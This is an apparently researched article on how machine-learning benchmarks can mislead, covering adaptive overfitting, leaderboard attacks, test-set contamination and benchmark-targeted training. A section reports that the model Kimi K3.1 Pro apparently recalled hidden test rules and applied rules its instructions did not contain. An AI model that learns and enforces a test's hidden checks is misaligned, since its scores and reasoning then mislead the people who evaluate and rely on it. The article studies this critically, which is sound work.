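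Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, avoids this limit by tracking only the best result so far, since a leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It publishes a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the developer learns only that the model didn't set a new record. Random answer sheets almost never set a second record, so the attack has nothing to combine.

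With a margin of 4 points, there can be at most 25 records between 0 and 100%. By the counting argument, 1,000 submissions then have about 10^50 possible histories, which lowers the bound on the error from 68 points to about 8. The published record can also lag behind the best score by up to 4 points. The guarantee is still loose, but a million submissions would raise the bound only to about 12 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), which tested the Ladder under deliberate attacks, describes it as a real improvement on publishing every score, which cannot protect careless participants from overfitting.

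### New test sets for old benchmarks

The main image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, had no such protection. Anyone could download the labelled images and test as often as they liked. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, evaluates a model after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best on the same images researchers use to report their results.

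Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for overfitting by repeating the process used to build the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the benchmark, and matched the keywords within each class. Two of the researchers filled the role of the original student labellers, and the final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Online workers then selected the images that belonged to each class, following instructions similar to the original ones, which produced 10,000 new test images.

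Every model scored lower on the new images. The table shows six of them, from older to newer within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
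| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Recent models lost less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. Adaptive overfitting should have had the reverse effect, because recent models came after more years of tuning on the same images. Across all the models, each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. From AlexNet to PNASNet, for example, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

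A slope above 1 partly reflects the scale, because the new tests were harder and left more errors to remove. PNASNet makes 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original ImageNet images and 50% fewer on the new ones, so by that measure slightly less than the full gain carried over. If recent gains had come from fitting the old images, progress would level off on the new test, but it doesn't on either scale.

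The drops seem to come mainly from the choice of images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, each with a different rule for how many workers had to agree that an image belonged to its class.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
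| Highest share in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions have correct labels and come from the same pool of photographs. The headline results use the first version because its selection rate was closest to that of the original images, which workers selected 71% of the time, but the match was imperfect. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. With only about ten votes per image, a doubtful photograph sometimes gets nine by luck. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful photographs than the original test did, so a new image with nine votes was, on average, less clear than an original image with nine. Selecting images by this noisy measure made the new test harder than intended, so the replication was itself affected by the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. After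 correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Recht and colleagues acknowledged that years of reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount without changing the slope or the ranking. Ruling this out requires new questions from exactly the same source. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, comes close to providing them. Competitors see their scores on one test set throughout a contest, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, a contest lasts only months, so it involves less reuse than ImageNet saw over a decade.

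Researchers have used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, since the 1990s. Its creators distributed only part of their test data, and Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the rest in 2019. They observed no overfitting on the recovered digits, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019).

### Why heavy reuse did little harm

Mania and colleagues explain the result by the similarity of the models. Suppose two models are each right on about 80% of 10,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of the images, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. A developer who picks the best of many similar models therefore benefits much less from chance than one who picks from the same number of unrelated models.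 This also helps to explain why rankings carried over when scores did not, since a one-point lead is 1.8 standard deviations for the unrelated models and 4.5 for the similar ones.

A second explanation is that a model is hard to publish unless it clearly beats the best earlier one, so most small fluctuations in scores never influence anyone else's work. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. In effect, the research community runs the Ladder without intending to. Developers' designs also usually have some reason to work on other images, whereas the attack combines a thousand guesses that have nothing in common except that they happened to do well on one test. Hardt and Recht do not believe that similarity and the leaderboard principle explain everything, and the replications offered little evidence for preferring one to the other.

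More direct evidence comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who deliberately broke the textbook rule against choosing settings on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and trained a model with each. They then compared the model that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. The difference between the two models' test scores measures how much choosing on the test set inflates the result.

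The inflation was statistically significant on every benchmark, but the two choices had the same test score in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10, almost always because they were the same model. The figure was 41% for MNIST-1D, a simplified version of the digit task, and 13% for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On the image benchmarks, the average inflation was about half the ordinary variation between repeated runs. On MRPC, it slightly exceeded that variation for four of the eight model designs. Rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report tuning on the test set openly.

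That conclusion goes further than the experiment, because the 30 combinations in each run were drawn at random, regardless of earlier scores. The experiment therefore measures the effect of choosing from a fixed list, which theory predicts is small. It provides little evidence about thousands of rounds in which researchers base each design on the last result. It also shows why a comparison is unfair if only one side has tuned on the test set.

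### Hardt's defence of benchmarks and its limits

Moritz Hardt builds on these findings in a general account of benchmarks, published as a 2026 book and as an essay of nearly the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away, but they put them on the internet. Benchmarks shouldn't have worked under those conditions, yet the image benchmarks guided nearly a decade of real improvement. Hardt argues that researchers had misjudged what benchmarks are good for. The ranking of models tends to stay the same from one dataset to another, even though a model's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one.

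His strongest example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A reliable ranking is enough for choosing which design to develop further, but a hospital or a car maker can't use it to work out how often the chosen model will be wrong.

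Most of the designs in the ImageNet comparisons learned from the same training images, so a better score usually meant a better design. Language models lack this advantage because each developer trains on a different huge collection of text from the open web, and one model may have seen much more material resembling the test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers permit further training.

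Language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order less stable. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, A leads on average rank, with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added that finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A falls to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders. He told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks are broken but can be repaired, so he does not assume that the record of the ImageNet years will continue by itself.

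Having many tasks also weakens the leaderboard principle. Only a new record attracts attention when there is one overall score, but with ten task scores a model can be the best at coding, at translation or for some weighting of the two, and each of these results can guide later work. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this matters in the worst case. For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to track the best model grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users may weight the criteria as they like, and the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as fast as if the benchmark reported an accurate score for every adaptive submission.

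Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent every question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. A final router then sent each question to the model chosen by most of the routers that had looked successful. In one version of the attack, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on one. They repeated each attack 250 times and counted how often the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

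| Benchmark | False winner, overall records only | False winner, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Requiring a clear margin before releasing feedback reduced the problem, as expected from the Ladder. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the rate of false winners to 8% with overall records and 67% with task scores, but larger margins also hide real improvements.

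These attacks were deliberate and used between 2,000 and 33,000 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But the attacks show that the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle, where competitors mostly tried to improve a single score, need not apply to benchmarks that report many scores. A leaderboard with hidden answers can make the attack impractical by accepting only a few submissions a month. If the questions and answers are public, developers can score their own models as often as they like.

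## Test questions that enter the training data

Each benchmark score reveals only a little about the test questions, but a model that trains on the questions can learn the answers directly. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in the training data. It often happens by accident, because developers collect trillions of words from the web and most benchmarks are on the web too. Its effect on a score depends on how much the model remembers and how many of the questions it could have answered anyway. In November 2026, researchers showed that one new model could recite 96% of a well-known coding test. They also published an adjusted average for the model that was 16.6 points lower, but their own figures suggest that the real inflation was much smaller.

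### How questions get in and what they add

The simplest way for test questions to enter the training data is through a copy of the benchmark. Researchers publish test files on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face so that others can use them, and people then repost the questions in papers, tutorials and forums. The model can learn the answer along with the question if both appear on the same page. Otherwise, it becomes familiar with the wording but still has to work out the answer.

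A model can also learn the answer to a test question from a paraphrase or translation of it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions. Its benchmark scores rose to match those of GPT-4, a far stronger model, and ordinary searches for matching text did not catch the reworded questions.

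Training data can contain the answers to a coding benchmark even if the model's developer removes every copy of the benchmark. Many coding benchmarks take tasks from public software projects, whose records contain the bug report, the discussion and the fix. Programmers also post their solutions to popular exercises.

Contamination can also happen after the first stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If these include tasks from a benchmark, the benchmark's hidden tests determine the reward, so the model can learn what the tests require without reading them.

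A simple formula shows how much a leak can add. Suppose that a model would answer a fraction *p* of the questions correctly by itself, and that a fraction *f* of them leaked, regardless of difficulty. On a leaked question, the model recalls the right answer with probability *r* and otherwise works as usual. Recall helps only where the model would have been wrong, so

expected score = *p* + *fr*(1 − *p*).

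If half the questions leaked and *r* is 0.8, a model with a true rate of 60% scores 76%, a gain of 16 points, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 94%, a gain of 4 points.

### Looking for contamination

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3, flagging test items that shared about 13 consecutive words with the training text (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). This kind of search misses paraphrases and translations. It also flags harmless overlaps, such as a well-known passage that a question quotes. Outsiders can rarely run it, because most developers keep their training data private.

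Outsiders can instead measure how well the model predicts the test's text. A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and its loss on a text is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. Memorised text has a low loss, but so does any text that is easy to predict. In *Skywork*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the loss on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, with the loss on similar problems written by GPT-4. A lower loss on the real test suggests that the training data included test questions, although a difference in writing style could have the same effect. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

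Another way to check for contamination is to give the model the first part of a test question and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu (2024), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, did this with and without naming the benchmark. If a model completes the question more accurately when given the benchmark's name, the question was probably in its training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that part of the question is already in the input, so an accurate completion could have other explanations. The method can also miss contamination, since a model may have memorised an answer but be unable to reproduce the question word for word.

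A more rigorous test uses the order of the questions. In most benchmarks this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. In the simplest version, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), who developed this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found little evidence of pervasive contamination in several public models. However, the test can't detect questions that the model saw separately or in a different order.

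In a fifth method, Qin and colleagues let the model keep writing after it has answered a question. If it then produces other questions from the same test, with answers, exposure to the test is usually the only plausible explanation, because the input contained no part of those questions. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the model may remember questions that this prompt doesn't bring out.

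### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

The study covered four public base models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. A base model is a language model that has had its first training on large amounts of text but no further tuning. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the software stops the output after the answer. Qin and colleagues turned off this stopping rule and let the models write up to a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

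They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. For coding problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked equally well did not count.

After answering a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the order of the test file, with their solutions and the original misspelling "examble". In another output, it wrote 15 further questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, and 14 of them matched the originals exactly. The order suggests that the training data contained copies of the test files rather than just scattered quotations.

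The table gives the share of items that leaked on six of the benchmarks, followed by the averages for all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
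| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The rates are not comparable between benchmarks, because the output limit was 4,096 tokens for GPQA-Main but only 256 for MMLU, which left room for far fewer extra questions. Some matches also have explanations other than leakage. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models matched 13 to 14% of its items. Qin and colleagues do not regard these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still count the matched items as wrong in the adjusted averages, which accounts for more than a third of the points that the DeepSeek and Tencent models lose.

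Baidu's release announcement, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), calls the model "a clean research baseline", meaning that it has had no later training, not that Baidu removed test questions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B* that the training data included code changes, bug reports, code reviews and automatically generated tests. These might contain HumanEval solutions, but they would not explain the science questions. By 24 November, Baidu had also released the weights of a model trained further from this one, according to IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源*. That model may have inherited some of the memorised answers.

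### What the adjusted score measures

Counting the leaked questions as wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but this assumes that the model would have failed all of them if it had never seen them. On HumanEval, only six questions were not flagged as leaked, so the adjusted score could not exceed 3.7% however good the model was.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of items that did not match gives the model's accuracy on those items. Dividing the points lost by the share that did match gives its accuracy on the leaked ones. For GSM8K, these are 17.21 / 0.199 ≈ 86% and 74.00 / 0.801 ≈ 92%. The same calculation for four benchmarks gives these results for ERNIE:

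| Benchmark | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items | Best original score of the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% (6 items) | 98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 85.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 50.9 |

Leaving out the leaked questions instead of marking them wrong gives ERNIE an average of about 84 over all 20 benchmarks, 1 point below its original average and still the highest of the four. Its fall to last place therefore comes almost entirely from assuming that it would have got every leaked question wrong.

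An average of 84 may be too high, however, because items that did not match could also have leaked. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval but tests the programs more thoroughly and has some different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solution, so the strict rule leaves most of them in the score. Marking every item whose question ERNIE reproduced as wrong lowers its average to 60.93. The adjusted average of 68.55 is therefore a safe lower limit for an uncontaminated score only if few of the remaining items leaked.

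The strict rule also distorts the comparison between leaked and other items because it requires the correct answer. A question the model has memorised and can solve is therefore more likely to match than one it has memorised but gets wrong. Grouping items by whether ERNIE reproduced the question avoids this problem. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE was right on 68% of the 200 questions it reproduced and 52% of the other 248. The gap is 16 points (standard error about 5), instead of 26 under the strict rule, though the reproduced questions might also have been easier.

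If ERNIE had been right on 52% of all the questions, its GPQA-Main score would have been about 7 points lower, roughly level with the best of the other models. Contamination could therefore explain most of its lead on that test. On OpenBookQA, where far more of the questions leaked, contamination probably added only a point or two because the test is easy for all four models. ERNIE also leads on MATH-500, by 74.6 to 69.2, and none of those questions matched in full. This is some evidence that ERNIE is a strong model whose scores the leak inflated, rather than a weak one that depends on memorised answers.

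### How long the effect lasts

Researchers measure the effect of contamination by deliberately adding some test questions to the training data and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on questions they left out. They do this because an audit of a finished model can't show what it would have scored without contamination.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions into training data up to 144 times. Their models had up to 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 40 billion tokens of text. At the commonly recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, even minor contamination inflated the scores. With more than five times as much text, models could forget even questions inserted 144 times, because later training adjusts the same parameters to fit other material. Bordt and colleagues estimate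 that many large models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

ERNIE is an exception. It can recite most of three test sets, even though Baidu trained its 280 billion parameters on 33.5 trillion tokens, or about 120 tokens per parameter, six times the rule of thumb. The ratio is about 2,400 if we count only the 14 billion parameters active for any one token. The training data may have contained many more copies of the questions, or the copies may have come late in training, when the model had little time to forget them.

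Larger models may also gain more from the same exposure. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation test material to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they included both the original sentences and their translations, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. This inflation was 2.5 times that of the smaller model. Including only the originals or only the translations generally had a smaller and less consistent effect. Results on forgetting in small models may therefore understate how long contamination lasts in large ones.

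### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The evidence on later training comes mainly from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the model on the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In this benchmark, a model carries out practical tasks on a computer, and hidden tests check the result. The tests are hidden only while the model works, because the benchmark's developers distribute the dataset online.

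In a technical report for R40 Research, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined the model's written reasoning. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Kimi K3 never did. When a task file was edited to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is the most informative result, because a model that had only guessed a sensible requirement should have followed the new text. The report has not been peer reviewed.

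Qin and colleagues repeated the main test with one attempt per task. An automatic judge checked whether the model stated hidden rules that appeared in neither its instructions nor anything it had read during the task. K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1 of 63. If the two models were equally likely to state such rules, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a second test, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6 of 66.

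One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden tests use for all four voices. Music textbooks give conventional ranges, so this could partly be a good guess. The model's behaviour on a task about measuring radioactivity in food is harder to explain that way. It considered an extra correction to its calculation and gave a physical reason for it, but rejected the correction because it concluded that the instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the hidden test accepted the uncorrected answer.

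An automatic judge can misclassify a good guess as recall, which may explain the six tasks for K3 in the second test. The results also don't show how K3.1 Pro learned the rules. Its training data may have included the published tests, or it may have been rewarded for passing them. Neither Moonshot nor Baidu is known to have replied to the findings.

The effect on the score is uncertain too. The flagged tasks could have inflated K3.1 Pro's score on the 63 tasks by anything from zero, if it would have passed all nine anyway, to 14 points, if it passed them only because it had already learned the rules. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark was 7.5 points, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The same article reports that K3.1 Pro also did better than K3 on a leaderboard based on real users' sessions, so at least some of its improvement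 probably doesn't come from memorising tests.

### Keeping test questions out of training

Before training a model, developers can search the training data for test questions and delete them. This fails if the search misses reworded copies, and mistakes are expensive to correct. A bug in GPT-3's filter left some test questions in the training data, and OpenAI decided that retraining would cost too much. Developers also can't search for questions from benchmarks they don't know about.

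Benchmark authors can make their questions easier to find in training data by putting a unique string of characters in every file. This marker helps only if people who copy the questions keep it and developers look for it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had such a marker, but parts of the benchmark still entered GPT-4's training data by mistake, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its published results.

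Keeping the questions private is more effective. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. However, outsiders can't check private questions for errors. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so their secrecy depends on what the developer does with them.

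For public benchmarks, Qin and colleagues want developers to report how they removed test questions from the training data and to publish scores adjusted for contamination. Reporting accuracy separately for leaked and unleaked questions would be more informative than marking every leaked question wrong, provided that enough unleaked questions remain. HumanEval has only six unleaked problems left for ERNIE, which is too few for that comparison, so only newly written problems could show how well the model programs.

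## Training towards a test without seeing its questions

A developer can prepare a model for a test while keeping every test question out of the training data. Benchmarks usually come with sample questions, a fixed answer format and a description of the grading, which is enough to produce thousands of similar practice questions. This is benchmark-targeted training, often called benchmaxxing. It breaks no rule and may teach the model something useful, but it becomes over-optimisation when the benchmark score rises much more than performance on other tasks that need the same skill. In experiments on fairly small coding models, almost none of the gain carried over. The evidence about the largest models is much less direct.

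### How developers prepare a model

The simplest method is to write more questions. For a test of school mathematics, a developer can give a strong language model the benchmark's practice problems and ask for new ones with different people, objects and numbers. A program discards the problems with wrong answers, and the developer trains on the rest. The model learns arithmetic from these problems, but it also learns their usual length and number of steps. Training on reworded copies of the test questions is contamination.

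A second method is to train the model on the answer format. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test with four options. It has seen few such tests, so when it knows the answer it picks the matching letter only half the time and otherwise guesses. Its score is

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) + 0.4 × 0.25 = 47.5%.

After training on the format, the model always picks the right letter when it knows the answer, so its score rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. It has gained 22.5 points without learning any new facts, and people who ask it questions in their own words will notice no difference. However, if rival models have already had this practice, 70% is the fairer figure to compare with their scores.

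The third method uses reinforcement learning. An environment here means a task, the tools for working on it and a grader that turns the result into a reward. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, shows how easily a developer could build environments that resemble a test. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has met the answers by accident. But Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page also documents the format of the tasks, including the instructions that the model sees and the files that set up its working environment. A developer could follow the same pattern with other projects:

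1. Take an open-source project that the benchmark doesn't use and fix its code at one version.
2. Write a request for a new feature in the style of the benchmark's instructions.
3. Write tests that check what the finished program does.
4. Let the model attempt the task many times, and adjust it towards the attempts that pass.

After thousands of such tasks, the model may well be a better programmer. It will also have learned how much detail the requests usually give, what the tests tend to check and how to use the harness (the software around the model during a test). DeepSWE's leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, so practice with that harness could raise a score by itself. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that many companies publish coding scores without saying which harness or prompts they used. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how closely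 the test resembled the training.

### When preparation is ordinary teaching

Teachers also set practice questions, which is fine if pupils learn the subject from them. The important measure is the share of the gain that carries over to a different task needing the same skill. If 90% carries over, the practice mostly taught the skill, but if only 10% does, most of the gain is specific to the benchmark.

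The answer depends on which second task we choose, and that should depend on what the developer claims. A developer who says a model has become better at fixing bugs in Python projects should show gains on Python projects outside the benchmark. A developer who says the model has become better at programming should also show gains on other kinds of programming tasks.

Fresh questions of the same kind are a poor way to detect this type of training, as they were in the 1991 school study. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lists a failure to do well on "perturbed or freshly written variants" as the evidence for benchmaxxing. But it also describes benchmaxxing as training on data from the same distribution as the benchmark, which should help with new questions too. If a model does worse on fresh questions that are no harder, leaked questions are at least as likely an explanation as targeted training.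 A second test can detect targeted training only if it changes something that the practice material kept fixed.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Experiments support Hardt's proposal to give every model the same extra training before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt tried it in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They use "training on the test task" to mean any training practice that uses knowledge of the test, and they state that it is not misconduct.

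They compared more than 50 base models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. Newer models also tend to be larger and to learn from more text, so the researchers had to separate the effect of being newer from the effect of more computing. They fitted the equation

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

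where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of computing used in training and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log *C* passes the threshold *c*, and then rises at the rate α. The number of interest is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computing.

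Before the extra training, θ, the advantage of the newer models, was large and statistically significant on both benchmarks. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to almost nothing and was no longer statistically significant. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the extra training had not brought all the models to the same level.

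A further experiment suggests that question format is part of the explanation. ARC and HellaSwag are older tests of science and common sense. Testers often score them by checking which complete answer the model considers most probable, without showing it lettered options. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage over older ones after accounting for the computing they used. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, an advantage appeared, and giving all models the same preparation removed it. Both versions covered the same facts, so newer models had probably had more practice at choosing between lettered options.

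The mathematics result is harder to interpret because θ would fall to zero under either of two explanations. The newer models may have learned only how to handle the test, which the older models then also learned by studying 600,000 problems. Or the newer models may have learned more mathematics, and the extra training may have taught the same mathematics to the older ones. The experiment shows that a modest amount of further training is enough for the older models to catch up, but not that the newer models' advantage was useless to people who wanted help with mathematics. Separating the two explanations would require a third mathematics test, unlike both GSM8K and the practice problems.

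By design, the equation also excludes any progress that came from using more computing. People who switch to a newer model still benefit from that progress, so models may have been improving even if θ is zero. But a θ of zero means that beating an older model on MMLU with the same amount of training computing is weak evidence of a better training method, unless both models had similar preparation for the test.

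The "emergence" in the paper's title refers to abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, small models score no better than chance, and accuracy rises only above a threshold amount of compute, *c* in the equation. Training models more for the task lowered this threshold. The apparent jump therefore partly reflected the point at which models became able to handle the test, which targeted training let them reach with less compute.

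### Coding models trained for SWE-bench

Some developers have published both a base model and a version trained for one benchmark, so the share of the improvement that carries over can be calculated. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a Python project. The seven models they examined were trained on step-by-step records of AI agents working on such problems.

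The researchers built their own tests from Django, a widely used web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the training had taught general skills for working on large programs, they reasoned, it should help with other tasks in the same code. They wrote three tests around single methods, which are short named blocks of code:

- **Generation:** write the body of a method from its description and the rest of the file.
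- **Completion:** write the second half of a method from the first half and the code before it.
- **Repair:** find and correct a damaged method, using the error report from a failed test run.

They added 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench as a test less similar to the target benchmark. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, relative to the model each developer started with.

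| Model after training | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
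| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

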